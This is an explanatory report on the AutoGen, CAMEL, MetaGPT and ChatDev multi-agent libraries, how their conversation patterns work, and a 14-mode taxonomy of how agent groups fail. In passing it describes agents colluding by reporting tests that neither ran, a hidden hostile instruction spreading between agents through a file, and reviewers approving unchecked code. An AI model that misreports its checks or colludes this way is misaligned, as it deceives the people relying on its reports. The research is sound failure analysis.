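# Open multi-agent libraries and the study of how interacting language-model agents fail

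## The four libraries and why safety researchers use them

AutoGen, CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev are open-source software libraries for building systems in which several AI agents work on one task by sending each other messages. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. All four libraries appeared in 2023, and their developers wanted language models to do more useful work with less human help. AI safety researchers have since used the same libraries to study what goes wrong when language models talk mostly to each other. A group of agents can fail in every way that a single agent can, and also because information gets lost between agents or one agent builds on another's mistake.

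### Agents, role prompts and traces

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model with a standing prompt that sets its initial state, a record of the conversation that makes up its state from then on, and a way of acting on its surroundings, such as running a program. The study used 30 deliberately easy programming tasks, including the game of tic-tac-toe, which serves as an example here.

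If a user asks two agents, a programmer and a reviewer, to produce a tic-tac-toe program, both agents can run on the same model. Their roles come from their role prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before everything else. ChatDev's original programmer prompt opens with "You are Programmer". It then describes the agent and its partner as working at the same company and wanting to complete a customer's task, and the agent as having long experience in languages from Python to PHP. The reviewer's prompt differs only in the role name and the sentence about skills, which describes an agent that can assess source code, fix bugs and propose improvements.

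The library then does the carrying. It puts the user's request into both prompts and calls the model as the programmer, which returns some code. It copies that code into the reviewer's record and calls the model again, this time with the reviewer's prompt on top. Back comes, say, a complaint that the game never notices a draw. The library takes the complaint to the programmer, the model produces a second version, and so on until a stopping rule ends the exchange. This is already a multi-agent system: several agents arranged so that the output of one becomes input to another. (Papers often call the library a "framework".)

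At least with the models of 2023, a few sentences of job description changed how well agents performed, even when the underlying model stayed the same. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the roles from all their agents' prompts and left the rest of the system alone. The share of generated programs that compiled and ran fell from 88% to 58%. Without its role, which included a preference for graphical interfaces, the programmer agent wrote bare command-line programs instead of graphical ones.

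A trace is the full log of such a run, with every message, tool call and output. Cemri and colleagues include a short one in which three agents work out how many lawns a girl must mow to afford a jacket and two pairs of shoes. A problem solver works out that the answer is 17. A verifier then picks the coder to speak next, the coder writes a small program that also prints 17, and the verifier declares the answer found. Most traces are much harder to read. The 150 or so that the team first studied by hand averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

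### What the developers wanted

CAMEL was the first of the four libraries, initially released on 21 March 2023 according to the CAMEL-AI project (2023). Li, Hammoud and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia observed in *CAMEL* that a chat model needs a person to keep prompting it, and that the person often lacks the expertise to do so well, so they replaced the person with a second agent. In their running example, a human supplies only the idea of a trading bot and two roles. An agent playing a stock trader then gives instructions to an agent playing a Python programmer, which carries them out.

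The team also wanted to use the conversations to study how such agents behave and to train other models. They had the model invent 50 roles for each side and ten tasks for every pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations. As evidence that the method worked, they reported that human judges preferred the agents' solutions to a single answer from the same model, GPT-3.5, in 76% of comparisons, and preferred the single answer in 10%. That comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage somewhat, because GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote up their conversation as the solution the judges saw.

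ChatDev and MetaGPT both simulate a software company. A team led from Tsinghua University built ChatDev, in which agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester take a one-line request through design, coding and testing, with two agents conversing at each step. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), from the Chinese company DeepWisdom, KAUST and several other institutions, thought that this kind of free conversation invited confusion. They borrowed the standard operating procedures of real firms for MetaGPT, where a product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, and engineers write code from it.

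The two teams each tested their own system against the other's, and each found its own better. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Hong and colleagues scored programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) on seven tasks from their own collection, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. The tasks and scoring differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Both comparisons are typical of the founding papers, which set out to measure whether a system beat its rivals rather than how and why it failed.

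AutoGen has the widest scope of the four. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) came from researchers at Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University. It presents a general kit with no fixed company structure or roles. An AutoGen agent can draw on a language model, a tool, a person, or some mixture. The simplest arrangement pairs an assistant, which writes code, with a "user proxy", which runs the code or asks a person for comments, then sends back the result. The team built demonstrations in fields including mathematics, question answering, operations research and entertainment.

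None of the four teams built its library for safety research, though CAMEL's came closest. Li and colleagues said they hoped to serve fields including AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They also published a "Misalignment" dataset, in which agents play through malicious applications to show what an unaligned group might do. Still, their main experiments were about how to get two agents to finish a job.

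### Why researchers took them up

The most obvious reason to use these libraries is that anyone can read and change the code. A researcher who suspects that a reviewer agent passes bad programs because its role prompt is vague can rewrite the prompt and run the same tasks again. Cemri and colleagues did much the same with ChatDev when they told the testing agent to look for edge cases rather than settle for superficial ones, and changed which agents had the authority to end a conversation. A researcher can also plant a fault by giving one agent a corrupt instruction or altering a message between agents.

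Researchers can swap the underlying model just as easily. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks with four different models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o down to a small version of the open model Code Llama, and ran ChatDev on the same tasks with three of them. This setup lets researchers vary the model while keeping the library fixed, or vary the library while keeping the model fixed, which finished commercial products seldom allow. They can then begin to separate the model's failures from the library's.

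Runs are also quick and cheap. Qian and colleagues reported an average of 148 seconds and about 22,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that companies charge for) for one ChatDev program on GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues paid $0.92 for a MetaGPT run with one agent and $1.39 for a run with four. They measured longer times than the ChatDev team did, 541 seconds for MetaGPT and 762 for ChatDev, but both are under 13 minutes. A university group can therefore afford hundreds of runs, which it needs because the same agents may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

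Labelling the failures in a run could cost more than producing the run. In Cemri and colleagues' study, six experts each spent over 20 hours on the first 150 traces. The team used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label the full collection of 1,642, at an average of $2.45 for each MetaGPT trace.

The traces justify that expense because a score alone reveals so little about a group. In one case that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a service through a second agent that handled the phone. The login failed repeatedly, and the task failed with it. The trace shows that the phone agent knew what form the username should take but never told the supervisor, and the supervisor never asked. Someone who saw only the final result might have blamed a weak model or a broken service rather than the communication between the two agents.

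Manus shows what researchers lose without such a log. It is a commercial AI agent platform, and outsiders suspect that it consists of several agents, though its maker does not disclose the underlying model. Cemri and colleagues gave it their programming tasks, checked the resulting programs by hand, and found that it completed 60% of them. There they had to stop. They could not get full traces of what happened inside, so they had no way to label the failures in the other 40%. Their annotated collection includes OpenManus, an open-source system that Manus inspired, but not Manus itself. (One passage of the paper lists Manus among the annotated systems; the appendix and the table of traces make clear that this is a slip.)

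This is a weakness in the evidence as a whole, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. Researchers study the systems they can inspect, which are not necessarily the ones most people use. A company that has tuned its prompts and checks over many months may have removed some of the failures that appear in a research library, or introduced others. Studying the open libraries is a reasonable way to discover that a failure can happen, but it cannot establish how often that failure happens in commercial products.

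### Where the libraries stand now

Of the four libraries, AutoGen has most clearly changed status. According to Atlan's *What is AutoGen*, its last release with new features came on 30 September 2025, and "maintenance mode" was announced on 2 October, with a promise to keep fixing critical bugs and security holes. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page says that the library will get no new features, that the community will manage it, and that new users should start with its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) published a near-final version of the framework in February, and Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) announced version 1.0 in April. Microsoft was still adding to the framework in July.

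Microsoft's new framework keeps the basic idea of one agent writing and another reviewing. Microsoft introduced it with a short program in which one agent drafts an advertising line for an electric bicycle and a second agent reviews it, just as the programmer and reviewer did with a game in the earlier example.

Other developers also maintain an independent continuation, or fork, of AutoGen called AG2. After the split, Microsoft explained in its FAQ that it could no longer publish releases under the package name "pyautogen", because the package had changed owners without Microsoft's involvement. A paper that reports an experiment "with AutoGen" may therefore not include enough information for readers to repeat it, since they also need to know the branch and version. Cemri and colleagues used AG2 for their mathematics experiments.

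ChatDev 2.0, released in January 2026, replaces the simulated software company with a general tool for building workflows out of agents. Experiments on ChatDev from 2023 to 2025 therefore tested a design that is no longer the project's main focus. CAMEL's developers have also expanded their project, adding a social simulator called OASIS. MetaGPT was still a standard test subject in 2025, when it supplied more than a quarter of the traces in the Berkeley collection.

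Researchers have used these libraries to study three kinds of failure, and the tic-tac-toe pair can illustrate all of them. The first is a breakdown in cooperation. The reviewer might approve a game it never ran, or the two agents might keep thanking each other after the work is over, as Li and colleagues saw in CAMEL. The second is the spread of something harmful. For example, the programmer might read a file that contains a hidden hostile instruction and pass the instruction to the reviewer along with the code. The third is collusion, in which agents coordinate against the joint task or against an outsider. For example, both agents might report that the program passed tests that neither ran.

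Whether results on any of these libraries will outlast the library itself depends on what causes the failures. Failures caused by the wording of ChatDev's 2023 prompts will disappear when those prompts are replaced, and a better model may remove those caused by the limits of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. Their data came from models of 2025 and earlier, so the conjecture is still unconfirmed. If they are right, and the failures start when one agent accepts another's output without checking it, the same failures should appear in Agent Framework or any other system arranged that way.

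## How the libraries make agents talk to each other

A multi-agent library needs rules for which agent speaks next, which messages that agent sees, how much of the conversation history it keeps, and when the conversation stops. If the library lets agents run the code they write, it also needs a way to execute that code. Together, these make up the library's conversation pattern. CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen use quite different patterns, and the choice of pattern affects which mistakes a second agent can notice.

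### CAMEL: one agent instructs, the other carries out

A CAMEL run begins with a vague idea from a person, such as the trading bot. Before the two main agents start, a third agent called the task specifier rewrites the idea as a concrete task. In Li and colleagues' example, it described a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the result. The person had not asked for this strategy. Li and colleagues prompted the specifier to be creative because they expected people without expertise to struggle to write a precise task. As a result, both main agents start from a guess about what the person wants and take it as given.

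The task goes into the role prompts of the two main agents. The stock trader is the "AI user", which also plans the work, and the Python programmer is the "AI assistant". They take strict turns. If $M_t$ is the list of all instructions and solutions up to step $t$, the next step is:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$$

In words, the user agent $U$ reads the whole list and writes a new instruction $I$. The assistant agent $A$ reads the same list plus the new instruction and writes a solution $S$. The library adds the pair to the list and repeats. Both agents therefore see everything that either has written. This is simple, but every call includes all the earlier messages, so the total amount of text the agents process grows with the square of the conversation's length.

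People write only the opening prompts. After that, each agent's output serves as the other's prompt. The team named this method "inception prompting" after the film *Inception*. The opening prompts have to anticipate problems that might arise later, and Li and colleagues describe four that occurred with pairs of GPT-3.5 agents.

In role flipping, the assistant suddenly started giving instructions and the user agent followed them. The team found that questions from the assistant could contribute to this. In other conversations the assistant kept its role but only repeated the instruction back, or gave what the team called "flake replies", promises that began "I will" and led to nothing. Some pairs fell into endless loops of thanks and goodbyes. The team reported that in some of these cases the agents recognised the loop but could not get out of it.

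Much of the prompt text is meant to prevent these breakdowns. The assistant's prompt includes the line "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" To discourage empty promises, every reply must start with the word "Solution" and give something specific, preferably with an implementation and examples. Each reply must end by asking for the next request, so that the conversation continues. The user agent must give one instruction at a time, in a fixed format, and must not ask questions. When it thinks the task is complete, it must reply with only an agreed marker word. Without the marker, the agents had no clear way to end the conversation, which led to the endless goodbyes. The assistant must also decline any instruction it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because it lacks the ability, and explain why.

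In addition to the prompts, CAMEL uses code that ends the conversation when the marker word appears, when either agent reaches the model's token limit, or after 40 messages. The code also ends the conversation if the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds, or if the assistant gives an instruction. CAMEL therefore abandons a run when it detects a role flip instead of repairing it.

A bigger weakness, at least for programming tasks, is that the user agent alone decides when the work is finished, and in the 2023 version neither agent could run code. The programmer could write a broken trading bot, the trader could accept it, and nothing in the basic loop would reveal the fault. Wu and colleagues, who built the competing library AutoGen, tried CAMEL on mathematics problems and blamed its failures mainly on its inability to use code or other tools. Their trial was preliminary, and they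 warned that their comparisons might hold only for the versions of the time. CAMEL does offer a different, optional remedy, a critic (either a person or another agent) who can choose between several proposals or comment on them before the conversation continues.

### ChatDev: a chain of short conversations

ChatDev keeps CAMEL's pair but replaces the single long conversation with several short ones. Qian and colleagues had run into the same flipped roles, repeated instructions and empty replies, and they adopted inception prompting to deal with them. They divided software development into design, coding and testing. Design is one subtask. Coding has two, writing a first version and completing it. Testing also has two: a code review, in which a reviewer reads the program, and a system test, in which the program runs and a tester works from the error messages. ChatDev always performs these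 five subtasks in the same order.

Two agents handle each subtask, one as the instructor and the other as the assistant. These positions are much like the user and assistant in CAMEL, but different agents fill them in different subtasks. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with ChatDev, lists seven roles: three executives, a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester. For example, the chief executive and the chief technology officer might talk during design, and the reviewer and the programmer during code review.

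In the paper's notation, the chat chain is an ordered list of phases, $\langle P^1, P^2, \ldots \rangle$, and each phase is an ordered list of subtasks. A single subtask $T$ looks like this:

$$T = \tau(C(I, A))$$

Here $I$ is the instructor agent, whereas in CAMEL's formula it is an instruction. $A$ is the assistant, and $C(I, A)$ is their entire conversation. The function $\tau$ extracts the solution from that conversation. The solution might be a sentence about the design or a set of code files.

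The extraction step determines what ChatDev carries from one phase to the next. Within a phase, agents keep the full dialogue, which Qian and colleagues call short-term memory. Between phases, the library passes on only the solutions, which they call long-term memory. The first prompt of the coding phase therefore contains the conclusions of the design phase but not the discussion behind them. The team wanted to fit the work into the limited input length of 2023 models and to avoid overloading agents with old messages. These are sensible reasons, but a programmer agent that receives only the conclusion cannot tell whether the designers rejected an alternative or never thought of it. The team measured the effects of some components by removing them, but did not do this for memory, so the size of this loss is unclear.

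A subtask ends when two attempts at modification leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The assistant marks an agreed solution with a fixed tag so that the library can find it. According to Lin and colleagues, if a pair agrees without stating its conclusion in the required form, ChatDev has the assistant reread the dialogue and extract the conclusion. None of these rules tests whether the agreement is correct. The code could stop changing because the program works or because the reviewer has run out of things to say.

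ChatDev's most unusual device is "communicative dehallucination". By a coding hallucination, Qian and colleagues mean code that is incomplete, will not run or does not meet the requirements, and they thought that vague instructions often caused it. If a reviewer merely tells the programmer to fix a missing dependency, the programmer may guess which one. Under the new rule, the programmer first asks for details, such as the exact name of the package and the class it needs, and only then changes the code. With a straight arrow for an instruction and a wavy arrow for a response, the ordinary exchange is $\langle I \to A,\ A \leadsto I \rangle$, repeated as needed. The modified exchange has a second loop inside it:

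$$\langle I \to A,\ \langle A \to I,\ I \leadsto A \rangle,\ A \leadsto I \rangle$$

This resembles the behaviour that CAMEL's developers tried to prevent, since questions from the assistant can lead to role flipping. ChatDev deliberately allows the reversal for one specific question at a time, then returns the agents to their original roles. The reversal seems to help. When the team removed it, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the share without unfinished code fell from 56% to 47%.

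Lin and colleagues criticize the fixed order of phases, arguing that different projects need different processes. In their alternative, a language model proposes a sequence of phases for each project. The model could make errors that a fixed order avoids, such as putting testing before coding or inventing a meaningless phase like "UsernameSet", so the team had to add a procedure that kept the sequences whose programs compiled most often.

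### What ChatDev's scores measure

Qian and colleagues evaluated ChatDev on 1,200 software requests in 40 categories, from games to office tools. A language model had largely generated the requests, and people had then refined them. They ran ChatDev and competing systems on GPT-3.5. In their headline result, ChatDev scored 0.88 and MetaGPT 0.41 on "executability", the share of programs that compile and run directly, whether or not they do what was requested.

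Two further measures cover part of the gap. "Completeness" is the share of programs with no placeholders where working functions should be. ChatDev scored 0.56 and MetaGPT 0.48. "Consistency" compares numerical representations of the request and the code to measure how similar they are in meaning. ChatDev scored 0.80 and MetaGPT 0.76. The team multiplied these two scores by executability to get an overall "quality" score of 0.40 for ChatDev and 0.15 for MetaGPT. Most of that difference comes from executability, because the other two scores are fairly close.

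A tic-tac-toe program that fails to detect a draw would probably get close to full marks, because it starts without an error, contains no stubs, and has code that is plainly about tic-tac-toe. The team reasonably chose these measures because writing proper tests for every kind of interactive program seemed impractical, but the 88% is therefore an upper limit on the share of programs that did what the user asked. Direct comparisons offer some independent support for ChatDev. Human judges preferred its programs to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases, though GPT-4 did so in only 57%.

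The team also stopped the chain early to see what each step contributed. The share of programs that ran was 77% after the first draft of the code, 74% after code completion, 81% after review and 88% after testing. Completeness rose from 41% to 62.5% when agents completed the code, then fell to 57.5% after review and 56% after testing. Perhaps some programmer agents got rid of a crash by replacing the code that caused it with a stub, but the averages cannot show whether this happened. The overall quality score still rose at every step.

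Reviewers and testers mostly dealt with gaps that were easy to see. Unimplemented methods accounted for about 35% of the reviewers' suggestions, and missing modules for about 46% of the errors in testing. The program stops with an error message naming the module when one is missing, but it gives no message when a rule about draws is missing.

The choice of model may explain part of the conflict with MetaGPT's own evaluation, which put MetaGPT ahead. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in MetaGPT, its average score on five tasks fell from 3.8 to 2.8 out of 4. MetaGPT's pipeline depends on long, precisely formatted documents, so it may need a stronger model than the one ChatDev's developers used to test it.

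### MetaGPT: documents in place of conversation

Hong and colleagues compared free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line of people. They also worried about idle chatter, such as a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch. In MetaGPT, each of the five roles therefore writes a particular document in a fixed format instead of chatting, and the next role works from that document. The team called the order and formats "standard operating procedures" and wrote them into the agents' role prompts, along with each role's name, goal and constraints.

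The product manager's requirements document contains goals, descriptions of what users want to do, and a survey of competing products. The architect's design lists the files and data structures and includes a diagram of how the parts call each other. A project manager splits the design into tasks for the engineer, roughly one for each file, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests for the finished code. Some roles have their own tools. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run programs.

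In MetaGPT, agents publish their documents to a shared message pool rather than sending them directly to each other. Any agent can look up anything in the pool, but each subscribes only to the messages relevant to its role. *multi agent 101*, a tutorial from DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, shows how little code this takes. The developer gives a role its actions and names the kinds of message it should "watch". The tutorial's coder agent watches for a user's requirement and starts work when one appears.

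The subscriptions determine the order of work, so no agent or manager has to choose the next speaker. Each agent acts once all the documents it depends on have arrived. Subscriptions also keep irrelevant material out of each agent's input. But an agent that could spot a mistake may never read the document containing it, because nobody thought its role would need that document.

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they overlooked errors. In a later version, the engineer agent writes and runs unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the code. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its stored messages, then fixes the code and reruns the tests, up to three times. On the seven software tasks in the main comparison, this cut the average number of corrections a person had to make from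 2.25 to 0.83 per program. It also raised the pass rate on two standard sets of short programming problems by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. Dividing the work into roles appeared to matter even more. In an experiment with only two tasks, an engineer alone scored 1 out of 4, while a team of four scored 4.

Hong and colleagues also published the documents from an example run, but some of them don't match the user's request. The user asks for a program "such that you can draw an image with it". The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, which reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The architect designs a colour meter too, and writes "The requirement is clear to me" under the heading for anything unclear. Yet the finished program in the paper is a drawing application. Most likely, somebody pasted documents from two different runs into the paper, so the mismatch is poor evidence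 that MetaGPT made this mistake. A real run could still fail this way, because the architect's format has a place for gaps in the requirements, and a requirements document on the wrong subject may not have any.

The same example ends with a test file that would check nothing as printed. The line that should load the engineer's code is commented out, so every test would crash at the start. A comment beside that line suggests moving the code into a separate file, but the engineer had already put it in a file with the name the comment gives.

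### AutoGen: a kit for building conversations

AutoGen leaves most of these decisions to the developer. Its basic component is the "conversable agent", which can send and receive messages. When a message arrives, the agent automatically generates a reply and returns it to the sender, unless a stopping condition applies. Once someone starts a conversation between two such agents, it continues without a central controller.

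In the standard pair of assistant and user proxy, the developer decides whether the user proxy consults a person at every turn, on some turns or never. Without human input, the user proxy runs any code in the assistant's message and returns the output or the error. This reply requires no language model, so it gives the assistant information that a reviewer's opinion cannot. The assistant's default prompt tells it to fix errors and try again, and to write the word "terminate" when everything is done. Developers can also cap the number of automatic replies. Wu and colleagues advise consulting a person at every turn at first, and removing the person only after the system has worked on a small scale. They point out that letting agents run code, for instance to install software, can be risky.

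They also acknowledge that language models do not follow every instruction, so a system needs other safeguards. In their chess demonstration, two agents play while a third, the board agent, checks every move against the rules and sends back an error if the move is illegal. When the team removed the board agent and instead told the players in their prompts to make only legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. CAMEL's "Never flip roles!" is the same sort of instruction, and CAMEL can enforce it only through code that ends the conversation.

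An extra agent can also help when agents get stuck repeating an error. On 134 text-based household tasks, an AutoGen pair sometimes kept making the same mistake. Wu and colleagues added an agent that stepped in at the first signs of repetition with a reminder of a basic fact, for example that one has to pick up an object before examining it. This improved performance by about 15% on average.

Developers can join pairs of agents into larger arrangements. The tutorial for AG2, the AutoGen fork, describes sequential chat, which passes a summary of one conversation into the next, much as ChatDev passes on solutions. It also covers group chat, in which several agents share one conversation. A group-chat manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to all the others.

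By default, a language model chooses the next speaker based on the conversation so far. According to Microsoft's reference pages for AutoGen, a person can choose instead, the library can pick at random or in a fixed order, or the developer can supply a function to choose. That function can also end the chat by choosing nobody. A limit on the number of rounds ends the chat if nothing else does, and one AG2 example sets it at six. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*, which covers versions before 1.0, adds explicit handoffs, where the developer specifies in advance which agent may pass work to which.

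Wu and colleagues compared a group of four agents with the standard pair on 12 handwritten tasks. One was to calculate how much a person would have made by buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at the highest. The group consisted of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and an agent that ran code. With GPT-4, the group solved 11 tasks and the pair solved nine. The difference in stopping was larger, as the pair failed to terminate properly on three tasks with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-3.5, while the group always stopped. Since the GPT-3.5 pair solved eight of the 12 tasks, it must have failed to stop on at least five that it had solved. When the team replaced the manager's role-playing prompt with a plain description of the task, the GPT-4 group solved only eight. Twelve tasks are too few to settle which arrangement is better, but the results suggest that solving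 a task and recognising that it is solved are separate problems.

Sending every message to every agent is not always desirable. For a tool that answers questions about supply chains, Wu and colleagues built a system with three agents: a Writer that produces code, a Safeguard that checks whether the code is safe to run, and a Commander that passes messages between them. They compared it with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, by 35% with GPT-3.5 and by 8% with GPT-4. The team says that keeping the agents' memories separate prevented shortcuts. The smaller gain with GPT-4 suggests that a stronger model benefits less from the split, at least for this task.

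### A missing rule in two of the patterns

Suppose a user asks for a tic-tac-toe game, and the first agent to write down the rules writes that three in a row wins but leaves out draws.

In MetaGPT, the omission goes into the requirements document. The architect, who subscribes to that document, designs a function that checks for a winner and returns nothing otherwise. The project manager assigns the function to a file, and the engineer writes it. The engineer then tests whether three crosses in a row win, and the test passes. If the quality assurance engineer writes tests from the same code and design, those pass too. But when the board fills without a winner, the game doesn't end.

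Every check in this sequence compares one agent's work with a document that already contains the mistake, so more checks of the same kind would add little. The mistake is most likely to be caught early, when the architect reads the requirements. The rules of tic-tac-toe appear many times in any modern language model's training data, so the architect may well add the missing case unprompted. But its job is to turn the requirements into a design, and for an unfamiliar program, such as a company's internal booking system, it would have no outside knowledge to fill the gap.

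In an AutoGen group chat, the same task could go to an engineer, a critic and an agent that runs code. If the engineer writes a game without draws, the manager broadcasts the code to everyone. The critic sees it next to the user's original request, with no requirements document in between, and can object immediately. The engineer's correction then reaches the whole group.

That depends on the manager giving the critic a turn. If the manager picks the code-running agent instead, everyone sees that the program starts without an error, and the engineer may declare the task complete before the critic has written anything. A critic who does get a turn has already read a confident message from the engineer and a report that the program works, so it may be less inclined to look for problems. A developer could make sure the critic speaks by fixing the order of speakers or by preventing anyone from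 ending the chat until the critic has spoken, but the critic might still not test a full board.

The table sets out the patterns as the 2023 papers describe them, with AutoGen's pair and its group chat on separate rows.

| Pattern | Who speaks next | Who sees what | What agents remember | What can run code | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | User agent and assistant take strict turns | Both see the whole conversation | Every instruction and solution so far | Nothing | A marker word from the user agent, a role flip, three rounds without an instruction, the token limit or 40 messages |
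| ChatDev | Instructor and assistant take turns; the pair changes with the subtask | The pair sees its own dialogue and earlier solutions | Full dialogue within a phase; only solutions between phases | The system test | For each subtask, two unchanged versions of the code or ten rounds; for the run, the last subtask |
| MetaGPT | Any agent whose required documents have arrived | Each agent sees the messages it subscribes to and can look up others in the pool | Published documents and each agent's stored messages | The engineer, with up to three retries | The last role finishes its work |
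| AutoGen, pair | Each agent replies automatically to the other | Both see the whole conversation | Messages sent and received | The user proxy | The word "terminate", a cap on replies or a person |
| AutoGen, group chat | The manager's choice, by default made with a language model | Everyone sees every broadcast reply | The shared conversation | Any agent that the developer equips to do so | A termination message, a cap on rounds or a selection function that chooses nobody |

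## How groups of agents fail at ordinary tasks

Real groups of agents make mistakes like the one in the made-up example of tic-tac-toe without draws. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to write well-known programs such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku, and one of its tic-tac-toe games declared the wrong winner. Only a third of ChatDev's programs were correct, although working versions of such games are easy to find online. For MetaGPT, the figure was 40%. The other systems were given different tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Those scores ran from 13% for a group of agents that operate everyday apps to 59% for AG2 on olympiad mathematics. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 series, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

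To describe what went wrong, the team drew up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 recurring failure modes in three categories. The October 2025 version of the study applies it to 1,642 traces.

### How the team built the list

The team started with no categories and derived them from the traces, a method social scientists call grounded theory. Six annotators with experience of agent systems read about 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2, HyperAgent (which fixes bugs in existing software) and AppWorld (which operates everyday apps). They tagged whatever seemed to go wrong, compared each new tag with the earlier ones, and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. Each system worked on tasks its developers had meant it to handle, so the list describes failures at ordinary work rather than at trick questions.

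Such a list is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. Three of the annotators therefore labelled 15 traces independently, in three rounds of five, and decided for each failure mode whether it was present. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "present". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

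The annotators agreed poorly in the first round, with a kappa of 0.24. They then split some failure modes, merged others and rewrote definitions. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of these two rounds, so it is based on ten traces.

Leaving out the first round is fair, since its purpose was to expose bad definitions. A bigger concern is that the same three people wrote the definitions and took the test. They spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, and someone who has only the written definitions may well agree with them less often. The list also shrank from 18 modes in the first round to 17 in the second and third, and reached 14 only in a fourth set of traces, so the two high scores probably apply to a slightly longer list than the published one.

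The fourth set seems to be the team's test on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems it had not used to build the list. Magentic-One is a general-purpose system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and handle files. Kappa on this set was 0.79. This figure is probably the better guide to how well the list works on a new system, though it too comes from a handful of traces.

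### The fourteen failure modes

The first category covers failures that the team traces to the system's design, such as its prompts, turn-taking rules and memory. The second covers breakdowns in coordination while the agents work, and the third covers poor checking of the result. Both sets of shares in the table come from the April 2025 version of the study. The right-hand column covers a little over 200 traces. The column to its left comes from a diagram of the team's method and apparently reflects an earlier stage of the labelling.

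| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Earlier count | April 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Agents redo work they have already done | 11.5% | 17.1% |
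| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier parts of the exchange | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents fail to recognise that the task is complete | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Coordination | Conversation reset | The exchange unexpectedly starts over | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Coordination | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 2.1% | 11.7% |
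| Coordination | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Coordination | Information withholding | An agent has important information and does not pass it on | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Coordination | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Coordination | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its stated reasoning | 7.6% | 14.0% |
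| Verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves things out | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | 13.6% | 6.7% |

These percentages are shares of all the failures the team labelled, and one run can contain several. The 17% for step repetition means that about one in six labelled failures was a repeated step, not that agents repeated steps in 17% of runs.

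A Wordle game illustrates the first category. Wordle players guess a five-letter word that changes every day, and the team asked ChatDev for a standard version with a daily word. ChatDev wrote a program with a short, fixed list of words. The team then explicitly asked for no fixed word bank and a new random word each day. ChatDev still used a fixed list and introduced new bugs, such as accepting invalid input.

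Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how ChatDev is designed to interpret a specification. They may be right, since the request passes through several short conversations before any agent writes code, and a requirement can get lost on the way. But the second attempt can be explained equally well by GPT-4o failing to follow a clear instruction. The team lists both among the causes of such failures. Classifying this failure mode under "system design" therefore assumes a cause that can't be determined from the trace alone.

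The team's main example of a coordination failure is the failed phone login described earlier, in which the supervisor was sending an email address where the service wanted a phone number. The team labels this failure as withheld information, but warns that similar behaviour can have other causes. An agent that seems to be withholding a fact may have lost it from a long conversation, and if an agent never acts on a fact, it may have ignored what it was told.

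In one verification failure, a chess program from ChatDev passed every review but still accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents had checked things such as whether the code compiled and had comments, but had not tested it against the rules of chess.

When a mistake starts early and a reviewer misses it, the team classifies it by its origin rather than as a verification failure. This makes sense for finding root causes, but it means the 21% for verification in the April count leaves out many runs that a better check would have saved.

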